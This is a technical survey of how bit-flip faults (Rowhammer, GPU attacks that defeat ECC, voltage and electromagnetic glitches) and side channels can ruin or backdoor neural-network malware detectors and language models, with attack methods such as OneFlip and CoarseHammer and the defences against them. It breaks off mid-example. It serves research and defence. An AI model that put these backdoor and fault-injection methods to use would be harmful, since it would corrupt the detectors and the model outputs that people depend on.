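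The results also apply less directly to a detector that runs as software on an ordinary processor. Its thresholds are in memory, where bits can still flip. But its comparisons use the same processor circuits as every other program, so a permanently stuck comparator would probably crash the whole device.

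## Bit flips in the weights of a neural network

A neural network uses nearly all of its weights for every verdict, so it lacks the protection that a decision tree gets from its separate paths. When a neural-network detector runs as ordinary software, its weights are in main memory, where another program may be able to flip bits without changing the detector's files. The damage from a flip depends largely on the format in which the weights are stored.

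### Why one bit can matter

In the usual 32-bit format, a number with sign bit s, exponent e and fraction m has the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m).

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction m is 0 and the stored exponent e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits adds 128 to e, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last exponent bit only doubles the weight to 1, and flipping a fraction bit adds at most 0.25.

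Many networks, especially on small devices, use quantised weights instead. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a step size that a whole layer shares. In the usual signed 8-bit form, the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its first bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. With a step size of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. That is a large change, but −1.23 is still within the layer's allowed range of −1.28 to 1.27.

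A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. This last step is known as ReLU. Suppose a small malware detector has two neurons that feed two totals, "malware" and "harmless", and the larger total decides the verdict. For one malicious program, the first neuron has an input of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so its output is 0.5. The second neuron's output is 2. The totals are

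malware: 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7

harmless: 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65

and the detector flags the program. If the top exponent bit of the 0.5 flips, the first neuron's output becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. The malware total is then about −3.4 × 10³⁷ and the harmless total about 1.7 × 10³⁷, whatever the second neuron adds. Nearly every program with a positive first input now passes. In a deeper network, the huge output also reaches every neuron in the next layer and swamps their other inputs.

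The 8-bit version of this detector stores 0.5 as 50. Flipping the sign bit gives −78, which represents −0.78, so the first neuron's sum is negative and its output is zero. The totals are then 1.8 and 0.6, and the detector still flags the program.

### What the attacker may want

Some attacks aim only to ruin a network's accuracy. A ruined network that sorts images into ten equally common classes is right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A malware detector has only two answers, so a ruined one might pass everything, which would help an attacker, or flag everything, which would soon draw attention.

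An attacker may instead want the network to give the wrong answer for one chosen input, such as a particular piece of malware, without changing its other answers. A backdoor is more flexible because it makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker with a backdoor in a malware detector could get any later malware past it by adding the trigger, while the detector would still catch other attackers' malware.

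### Finding the bits that matter

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in 19 image-recognition networks with 32-bit weights. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. For the five largest networks, the team estimated the share from samples of 20,000 parameters, because testing one of these networks in full would have taken about 942 days.

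Flipping the top exponent bit caused most of the damage, and only flips from 0 to 1 were harmful. About half of the parameters were vulnerable because about half are positive. A huge negative weight usually makes a neuron's sum negative, and ReLU then replaces that sum with zero. In the one network whose neurons let negative values through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable.

Changing the answer for a single image while losing less than 5% of overall accuracy was harder but still possible. In a network with 2.5 million parameters, about 8,000 of them could do this for one pair of classes.

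An attacker who only wants to ruin a network with 32-bit weights may not need to know anything about it. Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks using bit flips recorded from 12 memory setups. The simulated attacker could not control where in the victim program's memory the flips landed. On average, 15.6 of 25 attempts damaged a large image network, but the number ranged from one on the least susceptible memory to 24 on the most susceptible.

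When the team quantised a digit-recognition network to 8-bit weights, the share of parameters vulnerable to a single bit flip fell from 49% to zero. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) looked for damaging combinations of flips in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on a task with 1,000 classes. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

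Their method, progressive bit search, uses gradients as the evasion attacks on counter-based detectors did, but applies them to the stored weights instead of the inputs. If g is the gradient of the loss for one weight, the expected effect of a flip is

change in loss ≈ g × (new weight − old weight).

Suppose the stored weight is 5 and g is −0.01, so the loss grows as the weight falls. The attacker's best choice is to flip the sign bit, which changes the weight by −128 and gives an expected increase in loss of 1.28. Flipping the next bit, worth 64, would raise the weight and lower the loss by 0.64. Flipping the bit worth 4 from 1 to 0 would raise the loss by only 0.04.

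This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a sign bit is not a small change. The search therefore picks the most promising bit in each layer, flips it, measures the actual loss and flips it back. It then redoes the flip that raised the loss most and starts again with the damaged network. Larger networks also needed few flips, with 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 and 17 for AlexNet, which has far more weights than either.

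The attacker in this study has the network's weights and a few hundred sample images but not its training data. Rakin and colleagues flipped the bits in software, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could flip all 13 in real memory.

### Backdoors, from 84 flips to one

The same three researchers introduced the Targeted Bit Trojan in *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). The attack first finds neurons near the end of the network that strongly influence the class the attacker wants. It computes a trigger, a small patch of pixels that makes those neurons produce large outputs. Finally, it adjusts some of the weights between those neurons and the output so that the network assigns images containing the trigger to the chosen class, and works out which bits to flip to make those changes.

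*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), reduced this to one flip in networks with 32-bit weights. Their attack, OneFlip, avoids the top exponent bit, because flipping it could raise a weight to around 10³⁸, which would ruin the network and reveal the attack. It targets a positive weight below 1 that one flip can raise to between 1 and 2. For example, a weight of 0.75 has the exponent 01111110, and flipping the exponent's last bit changes the weight to 1.5. A weight of 0.07 has the exponent 01111011, and one flip multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.12.

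A weight of 1.5 has little effect when the neuron's output is 0.1. OneFlip therefore first chooses which bit to flip, then computes a trigger that raises that neuron's output to, say, 10. The neuron then adds 15 to the total for the chosen class and less to the others, whose weights are smaller. On one ten-class task, the flip and trigger together produced the chosen answer 99.96% of the time, compared with 14% for the trigger alone and 10% for the flip alone, about what guessing would give.

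The table compares these attacks with ROBBIN, published in August 2026. "Success" is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class.

| Attack | Network | Weights | Bits flipped | Success | Accuracy lost on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 84 | 92% | 9.6 points |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 413 | 93% | 2.8 points |
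| OneFlip | ResNet-18 | 32-bit | 1 | 99.96% | 0.01 points |
| OneFlip | VGG-16 | 32-bit | 1 | 99.4% | 0.16 points |
| ROBBIN | ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70–86 | about 90% | 5.3 points |
| ROBBIN | VGG-16 | 8-bit | 201–434 | over 90% | 2.2 points |

These attacks require the attacker to have the network's weights and some sample images, but *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), describes an attack that needs only partial knowledge of the network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes a one-bit backdoor for quantised networks, so such backdoors are not limited to 32-bit weights.

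*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs far more flips than OneFlip because it uses whatever flips a particular memory module produces. The attacker first maps which bits flip in the victim's memory. A search then matches four-kilobyte pages of weights to pages of physical memory and, after each trial, measures the combined effect of all the flips, including the accidental ones. Attacking the 8-bit ResNet-20 required only 13 to 16 such pages on the three modules tested.

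The accidental flips were a serious problem for OneFlip. When Roy and colleagues ran it against a 32-bit ResNet-20, it worked well on the memory module with the fewest weak cells. On the other two, its success rate fell to 83% and 67%, and the network's accuracy on normal images fell from 90% to 78% and 64%. These results may somewhat understate how well OneFlip works, because they come from a competing team that used its own trigger settings and hammered each page long enough to make the flips repeatable. Li and colleagues had carried out OneFlip on two machines with real memory. Still, an attack designed to flip one bit can flip others when it runs on hardware.

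Much of ROBBIN's own success comes from its trigger, which covers a tenth of the image and often fools the network without any bit flips. For ResNet-20, the trigger alone fooled the undamaged network 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. On one module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. An attacker who can already fool a detector half the time by changing the input may not think the improvement justifies a hardware attack.

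### Ruining a network without seeing its weights

Until recently, an attacker without the weights could do little to a quantised network, because random bit flips were mostly harmless. In November 2026, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues) introduced CoarseHammer, an effective attack that does not require the weights.

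The attack relies on quantised networks usually keeping some values at higher precision. Software usually stores the biases as 32-bit whole numbers, since there are few of them and rounding them would shift every output. Language models similarly keep the weights that rescale values between layers in floating point. Flipping bit 20 of a 32-bit bias changes it by about a million steps, whereas flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. A bias step is smaller than a weight step, but if a neuron's inputs are also 8-bit numbers, flipping any of the upper 17 bits of its bias still shifts its sum further than any single flip in a weight could.

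In ResNet-18, a random flip in one of these high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a random flip in an 8-bit weight did not lower it at all. The attacker therefore needs to know only the network's architecture (the types and sizes of its layers) to locate the biases. Abumandour and colleagues assume that an attacker can recover the architecture through side channels.

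When every intended flip succeeded, CoarseHammer reduced six image and speech networks to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs, with up to 32 flips each. For four language models it succeeded in at least 81.5% of runs, with up to 64 flips. The team then ran the full attack on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory. These are five of the ten networks:

| Network | Task | Flips that landed, average | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, median | Guessing |
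|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ten kinds of object | 13.9 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ten kinds of object | 10.0 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Is there a person in the picture? | 5.3 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 2.4 | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple-choice questions | 128.5 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Accepting any flip in the biases also makes the attack far easier to carry out, because weak memory cells are scarce. Suppose an attacker has tested m pages of memory and each bit in them can flip with probability p. The chance of finding a page that flips one exact bit is about mp. With one gigabyte of memory (262,144 pages) and one weak bit in 100 million, this is 0.26%. If L target bits are spread over C pages and any of them will do, the chance of at least one useful flip is

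1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C).

For the six image and speech networks, CoarseHammer's chance of landing a flip is at least 94.8%. In simulations of such memory, it reduced a network to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search and two later attacks never did. CoarseHammer succeeds less often than it lands a flip because one flip is often not enough.

CoarseHammer can ruin a network but cannot plant a backdoor. MobileNetV1 is the only network here with two possible outputs, so its result is the closest to what would happen to a malware detector. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as if it always reported a person or never did. An attacker who does not know the weights cannot predict whether a ruined detector will tend to report malware or miss it.

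### Flipping the code instead

The code that multiplies a network's weights is also in memory, so an attacker can flip bits there too. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library that several popular machine-learning frameworks use to multiply matrices. The researchers looked for instructions that jump to another part of the code if some condition holds. On Intel and AMD processors, the opposite instruction, which jumps if the condition does not hold, often differs by one bit. After the flip, the library takes the wrong branch and returns wrong products, but the program keeps running without an error message.

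The team tried 116 such instructions on ten combinations of network and image task. The most effective flips reduced accuracy from 72–76% to zero on a task with 1,000 classes, and from about 93% to 10% on a task with ten classes. Many of the same instructions worked against every network, so the attacker needs to know which framework the victim uses but nothing about the network.

The attack requires the victim to load the library as a separate shared file. If the developer has built the library into the program, Li and colleagues' method cannot locate the right bit. Other programs also use a shared library, so their calculations would go wrong along with the detector's, and someone might notice.

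### Checking the weights

A defender can try to make flips less harmful or to detect them. Limiting the size of each neuron's output reduces the harm by containing the huge values that flips in 32-bit weights produce. Hong and colleagues used a fixed limit to reduce the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 40%. Setting each layer's limit to the largest output seen in normal use preserved accuracy and left 5.3% of parameters vulnerable. Similar limits made no difference against CoarseHammer, because 8-bit networks already clip their outputs to nearly the same range.

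Another defence, Aegis, adds classifiers along the network and picks one at random to classify each input. With Aegis in place, progressive bit search needed up to 38 times as many flips. But CoarseHammer mostly hits biases near the start of the network, which nearly all the classifiers depend on, so Aegis raised its median number of flips only from four to six.

Several defences look for the damage instead. RADAR checks the top bits of the 8-bit weights, which gradient searches almost always choose. HASHTAG computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the data change, for the layers that such a search would target. NeuroPots adds decoy neurons with weights that the search is likely to choose, and checks them with checksums. All three save time by concentrating on the likely targets of a gradient search, but this leaves the biases open to CoarseHammer. ObfusBFA moves the parameters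 around in memory so that flips planned in advance miss their targets. It relies on random flips doing little harm, which is true for 8-bit weights but not for biases.

BitShield (2025) protects networks that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs, where attackers can target the code as well as the weights. It does not cover networks that a general framework such as PyTorch loads from a file. Abumandour and colleagues inferred these gaps from how each defence works. They tested CoarseHammer only against output limits and Aegis, so it is uncertain how the other five defences would perform.

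A small malware detector could check for bit flips by hashing all of its parameters, biases included, before every verdict. Li and colleagues object that periodic checks give an attacker time to flip a bit and use it between two of them, and that frequent checks take up processor time and memory bandwidth. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a four-gigabyte language model takes four seconds. But a detector the size of DS-CNN, with 22,600 parameters, takes up about 30 kilobytes, which the same routine could hash in about 30 microseconds.

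A hash of the weights would still miss FrameFlip, which leaves them intact. The self-test described for counter-based detectors classifies stored readings again and compares the verdicts, so it would catch a ruined network whether the fault was in the weights or the code. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the stored readings don't contain the trigger. Comparing exact scores instead of verdicts would help, since even OneFlip's altered weight slightly changes the score of any input that activates its neuron.

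### From images to malware

None of the seven attack studies described here, from Hong and colleagues to Abumandour and colleagues, tested a malware classifier. They all used image classifiers, except for one speech network and four language models. A flipped bit changes a weight in the same way whatever the network classifies, but several other conditions must hold for these attacks to work on a malware classifier.

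For a bit-flip attack to work, the detector must be a neural network, or at least a model that computes weighted sums. Progressive bit search needs gradients, which an ordinary decision tree does not have. The parameters must also be in memory that the attacker can disturb. CoarseHammer does not reach values that an accelerator keeps in on-chip memory, and many microcontrollers have no DRAM, the kind of memory that Rowhammer affects.

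Li and colleagues judged the practical risk of OneFlip to be low because companies often keep their models secret and the attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the network. Both obstacles are easier to overcome on an endpoint than in the cloud. Malware on a laptop already runs on the same machine as the detector, and an attacker can buy the security product and try to extract its model. However, a new version of the model would require a new search. When Li and colleagues trained their networks a little further, OneFlip's average success fell to 13% or less. The best combinations of bit and trigger still worked about 99% of the time, but the attacker would have to identify them.

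Small size does not protect a detector much, although a small network has fewer bits to hit, which is why Hong and colleagues left small networks out of their Rowhammer tests. CoarseHammer ruined DS-CNN, a small network, with two or three flips on average. Biases make up nearly 10% of DS-CNN's bits, a much larger share than in the bigger networks, and even flips spread at random over all its parameters ruined it in a third of runs.

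Backdoors are harder to transfer to malware detectors, because an attacker can set an image's pixels to any value, while a malware trigger has to exist in a working program. If the detector reads file features, a trigger might be quite easy to add, since a malware author can put extra strings or unused sections in a file. If it reads performance counters, the malware would have to produce a particular combination of events while it runs, and extra work can raise those counts but not lower them. OneFlip enlarges a positive weight that leads to the class the attacker wants, but a detector with a single malware score has no separate output for "harmless". The attacker would instead have to make a negative weight more negative, which the same kind of flip can do, and find a trigger that activates it.

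## How faults are caused on real machines

The attacks in the last section need only a few wrong bits, but an attacker has to produce those bits inside a running machine. An ordinary program can do this with Rowhammer. Causing faults through the voltage, the clock or electromagnetic pulses requires either administrator rights or equipment next to the chip.

### How Rowhammer disturbs a memory cell

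The main memory of a PC, phone or graphics card is DRAM. Each cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds, by reading the row and writing it back.

To read a bit, the chip opens its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and lets a little of their charge escape. One opening is harmless, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip misreads it. The next refresh then writes back the wrong value, which makes the error last.

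*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) lists the smallest number of row openings that flipped a bit in earlier laboratory tests: 139,000 for DDR3, an older kind of PC memory; 10,000 for its successor, DDR4; and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power kind used in phones and thin laptops. Newer chips pack smaller cells closer together, which makes them easier to disturb. A memory bank, a block of rows that share the same read-out circuits, can open a row about every 45 nanoseconds, or some 700,000 times in 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has plenty of time to reach these numbers. Ordinary programs seldom open a row that often because the processor keeps frequently used data in its cache, so an attacker has to force each access to go to the memory itself.

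### What has to coincide

Small manufacturing differences determine which memory cells are weak, so two modules of the same model have weak cells in different places. An attacker can search for these cells but can't create one where it would be useful.

The direction of the flip also matters. Some memory cells store a 1 as a charged capacitor and others as a discharged one. Since Rowhammer mostly drains charge, a given cell usually flips only from 1 to 0 or only from 0 to 1. The most damaging flips in 32-bit weights go from 0 to 1, so a cell that only flips the other way cannot produce them. The right part of the model must also be stored in a cell that flips in the needed direction during the attack.

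Some invented numbers show how unlikely this is by chance. Suppose a computer has eight gigabytes of memory, or about 69 billion bits. The attacker has found 20 weak cells that flip reliably, and the detector's model has 100 bits that would each do the intended damage. That makes 2,000 possible pairings of a cell with a bit. Suppose also that half of the pairings have the right direction. If the operating system puts the model in a random place, the chance that at least one pairing works is about

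2,000 × ½ / 69 billion,

or one in 69 million.

The attacker can improve these odds by influencing where the model is placed in memory. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually four kilobytes (32,768 bits) each. A program that has found a weak cell in one of its own pages can give the page back and try to get the system to reuse it for the model. If this works, the attacker can control which page of the model goes there, but not the position of each bit within the page, so a cell and a bit still match only once in 32,768 cases. The expected number of working pairings is now 2,000 × ½ / 32,768, or about 0.03.

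| | 20 weak cells | 2,000 weak cells |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a random place | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 690,000 |
| Attacker chooses the page | 3% | 95% |

The attack becomes likely to work if the attacker can choose the page and the memory has a hundred times as many weak cells. This calculation assumes that the attacker can place every page of the model, which is difficult on a busy machine. It also covers only one useful flip, whereas most attacks on 8-bit weights need several. Still, it shows why researchers put so much effort into finding more flips.

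### Eight flips on a graphics card

Until 2025, nobody had shown Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, although most large neural networks run on such cards. Graphics memory takes about four times as long to respond as a PC's main memory and refreshes its rows more often, so an attacker has less time between refreshes and can make fewer accesses in that time. Lin and colleagues made up for this by accessing the memory from many threads at once. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, they found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested.

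The attack targeted five image classifiers that stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which the top exponent bit is as sensitive as in the 32-bit format. Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a network, and even one lowered accuracy by between 56% and 80%, depending on the network. The attacker needed no administrator rights but had to run a program on the same card as the victim, which is possible when a cloud service lets customers take turns on a card.

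The card also had error correction switched off. Nvidia noted this in a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), and said that switching it on "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some owners prefer to leave it off.

In 2026, two independent teams used bit flips in graphics memory to take control of the whole computer. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in many computers' firmware settings. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on. Most of these experiments used workstation cards, but AI-Radar also lists a consumer card, the GeForce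 RTX 3050, as affected. All three attacks required error correction to be off.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

On these cards, error correction adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the mismatch between the data and the check bits shows which one, and the card corrects it. If two bits flip, the card can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip of a different bit. The card then flips that fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

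An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same 16 bytes. If n flips land at random among M blocks of that size, the expected number of blocks with a pair is about

n² / 2M.

The four banks on the A6000 hold half a gigabyte, or 33.5 million blocks. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about one millionth, so Nvidia's advice was sound against that attack. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so a thousand times as many flips would give a million times as many pairs.

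*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) achieved an increase of this size. The attack had to overcome target row refresh, a defence built into most memory chips since DDR4. The chip tracks rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because it can track only a few rows, attackers also open decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows next to the target. Earlier attacks on graphics cards opened the decoys as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor opens the decoys less often than those rows and exploits how rarely the defence acts on these cards.

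The team tested four banks on each of four workstation cards with error correction off. The formula above, applied to the number of flips they found, predicts the number of pairs fairly well:

| Card | Flips in four banks | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |

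The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips. Pairs were slightly more common than chance would suggest, but the large number of flips explains most of them. The A5000's rate, about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, is close to the 550,000 that researchers have reached in DDR4 memory on PCs.

The team then switched on error correction on the A6000. In four banks, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one per hour of hammering. Each such error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. After nine of these errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. The attack also caused one triple bit flip that the card wrongly counted as repaired.

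Lin and colleagues used that triple flip to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a program on the card can access, and from there gained full administrator control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. Some of the double flips also worked, because the card keeps using the damaged data for up to ten milliseconds before the driver stops everything, but they gave control of the host only if the IOMMU was off.

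The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports administrator control on all four cards with error correction on. The paper it covers demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the team turn on error correction.

Error correction still slowed the attack considerably. Without error correction, the team took over a computer through the A6000 in about a minute, including the search for a usable flip, but turning it on stretched the search to four days and the takeover itself to just under two minutes. Among the cards it tested, the team found no flips on those with HBM or GDDR6X, two other kinds of graphics memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

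The team had informed Nvidia in April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's security notice to 21 August. Nvidia now recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, watching the card's error reports, and restricting untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. Watching the error reports should help, since the attack causes many errors that the card can repair before causing one that the card can't. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, so software has to look for a sudden increase rather than a high total.

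### The attack that CNN reported

In late October 2026, CNN reported that attackers could make chatbots give dangerous answers by hacking the hardware they run on (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The research came from Eclypsium, which sells protection for firmware and hardware. Eclypsium worked with Nvidia on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) on Eclypsium's own site.

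*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an attack through the firmware and software of the computer that runs the model, not through Rowhammer or any other physical fault. Software usually verifies a model while loading it. Once the weights are in memory, a component with enough privilege can overwrite them, so the earlier check does not guarantee that the model producing the answers is unaltered. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" in the report quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

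In one demonstration, Eclypsium changed a model's weights remotely so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute and gave users no sign of it, according to 何 (2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

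According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must already control either a data processing unit, which handles a server's network and storage traffic, or the controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely, with certain protections switched off. Laptops and phones normally have neither, but endpoints also have a gap between checking a model and running it. A detector that verifies its weights only at start-up would miss a later change, whether from Rowhammer or from malware with kernel control, which is another reason to hash the weights before every verdict.

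### Memory in PCs and phones

The graphics-card results apply directly only to devices that run the detector on such a card, or that let malware use the card to take over the rest of the machine. Most security software on laptops and phones keeps its model in main memory, and the evidence for faults in main memory is older and in some ways stronger.

DDR4, which is still common in PCs, is clearly vulnerable. Target row refresh was meant to protect it, but attackers have used decoy rows to get around this defence since 2020. DDR5 resisted attacks for longer because each memory chip has error correction, which repairs single flips before the data reaches the processor, and because its refresh defence is harder to bypass. In 2024, the ZenHammer attack flipped bits on only one of the ten DDR5 modules tested.

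In *Phoenix* (2025), Meyer, Jattke and colleagues caused bit flips in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, which SK Hynix made between 2021 and 2024. They analysed how the modules' refresh defence repeats over time and synchronised the attack with its gaps. On a desktop PC with default settings, an ordinary program gained administrator control in as little as 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4%. SK Hynix is one of the largest memory makers, so many PCs are probably affected, but the result may not apply to modules from Samsung or Micron, whose defences differ.

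Phones and many thin laptops use LPDDR memory, which manufacturers solder in place. *Drammer* (2016) was the first Rowhammer attack to gain administrator control of Android phones, and *Half-Double* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2022) took over a Chromebook with LPDDR4X memory. LPDDR is therefore not inherently safe, and the low threshold of 4,800 openings for LPDDR4 suggests that its cells are easier to disturb than those of DDR4. But neither attack involved LPDDR5, which most recent phones use, or changed a neural network.

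The three main defences differ in how much they depend on the attacker's behaviour:

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target row refresh | Tracks a few busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early | Decoy rows and careful timing can hide the busy rows |
| Error correction | Repairs one flipped bit in a block and usually detects two | Several flips in one block |
| Per-row activation counting | Counts the openings of every row and refreshes the neighbours before a limit | Needs new memory chips and processors that support it |

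Counting every row's activations is the most promising defense because decoys can't push a row out of the count. JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, has included it in the DDR5 standard, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it. A software update can't add it to a memory chip that lacks the counters. Most laptops also lack the stronger error correction that servers have, in which both the memory chip and the processor's memory controller check the data.

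Rowhammer is therefore a realistic way to flip bits on some current PCs. Like GPUThor, the most successful attacks on PCs change the tables that control access to memory, which gives an ordinary program administrator control. The attacker can then overwrite a malware detector's weights directly, without having to find a weak cell for each bit.

### Voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults

Islam and colleagues made their detector unpredictable by lowering the processor's voltage, so that the processor sometimes read results before they were ready. Running the clock faster has the same effect. An attacker would use either method to make one particular calculation go wrong.

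Modern processors let software adjust their clock speed and voltage to save power, so some fault attacks need no equipment. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo changed these settings on an Android phone to break into TrustZone, a protected part of the processor that the phone's main operating system can't access. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2019), lowered the voltage of Intel processors to corrupt calculations in SGX, a similar protected area. Both attacks required control of the kernel or administrator rights.

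Intel responded to *Plundervolt* with updates that let computer makers lock the voltage setting, and many laptops no longer let software lower the voltage. Some let the owner unlock the setting in the firmware. The lock matters little for an ordinary malware detector, because an administrator can usually switch the detector off anyway. It matters more for a detector that runs in a protected area, because administrator rights alone would not be enough to switch it off.

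An attacker with physical access to the device can bypass such locks by connecting equipment to the circuit board and briefly interrupting the power supply or inserting an extra clock tick. An electromagnetic attack needs no electrical contact. A small coil close to the chip produces a short magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the chip's wiring. This can corrupt a value or make the processor skip an instruction. The attacker needs a pulse generator and a way to position the coil precisely, and usually has to open the device's case.

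These faults also affect neural networks. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023), Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and a laser to make a 32-bit microcontroller skip single instructions while it ran an image classifier. A skipped instruction can leave out part of a layer's calculation or end a loop too early, and the team used such skips to change the network's predictions without altering its weights. The same group also used a laser to change chosen bits of a network's weights on a microcontroller. Microcontrollers without DRAM are safe from Rowhammer, but an attacker with a laser and a laboratory can still cause faults in them.

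Timing is the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A Rowhammer flip lasts until something rewrites the memory, whereas most voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults last for an instant and have to coincide with the right calculation. Islam and colleagues' detector takes seven microseconds to reach a verdict. If it ran once in a given second and an attacker caused a fault at a random moment in that second, the chance of the fault occurring during the run would be seven in a million, and the fault would still have to change the verdict in the attacker's favour. Researchers usually solve this by programming the device to send a signal when the network starts. An attacker without such a signal has to infer the moment from something like the chip's power use, and do so again for every program the detector checks.

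## Side channels that reveal a model

The power measurements that help an attacker time a fault can also reveal the detector's model. Power use, running time, electromagnetic emissions and shared hardware are all side channels, which leak information that a device isn't designed to output.

An attacker can use a side channel to copy the detector's model, then test malware against the copy without risking an alarm. The attacker can also train a surrogate on the detector's answers, so a side channel is useful mainly when it gives a better copy or when those answers are hard to get. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks, point out that small errors in the recovered weights may hardly weaken an evasion attack.

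### How a running model leaks

The time a model takes to run can reveal details of its design. A decision tree that reaches its answer after three comparisons finishes sooner than one that needs six. In a neural network, the function each neuron applies to its sum can also affect the running time. ReLU is quick to compute, while some alternatives need exponentials. *Guess My Weight* (2026) lists these functions among the details that earlier attackers recovered from timing.

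Programs on the same processor often share a cache. A cache attack like the one Demme and colleagues learned to detect can show which pieces of code a model used and how often, and therefore roughly how large its layers are. The Cache Telepathy attack used this method to recover the layers of neural networks on a four-core Intel desktop. The attacker needed only to run a program on the same machine, but the attack depended on the network using a particular mathematics library.

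Power use and electromagnetic emission reveal more, because a chip uses energy whenever a bit changes. The current also creates a magnetic field, which a small probe near the chip can pick up. A recording of one run is called a trace. An attacker can often see the separate layers in a single trace, but finding the weights requires statistical analysis of many traces.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight, and its emission grows with the number of 1s in the binary result. The attacker is trying to decide between the weights 3 and 5:

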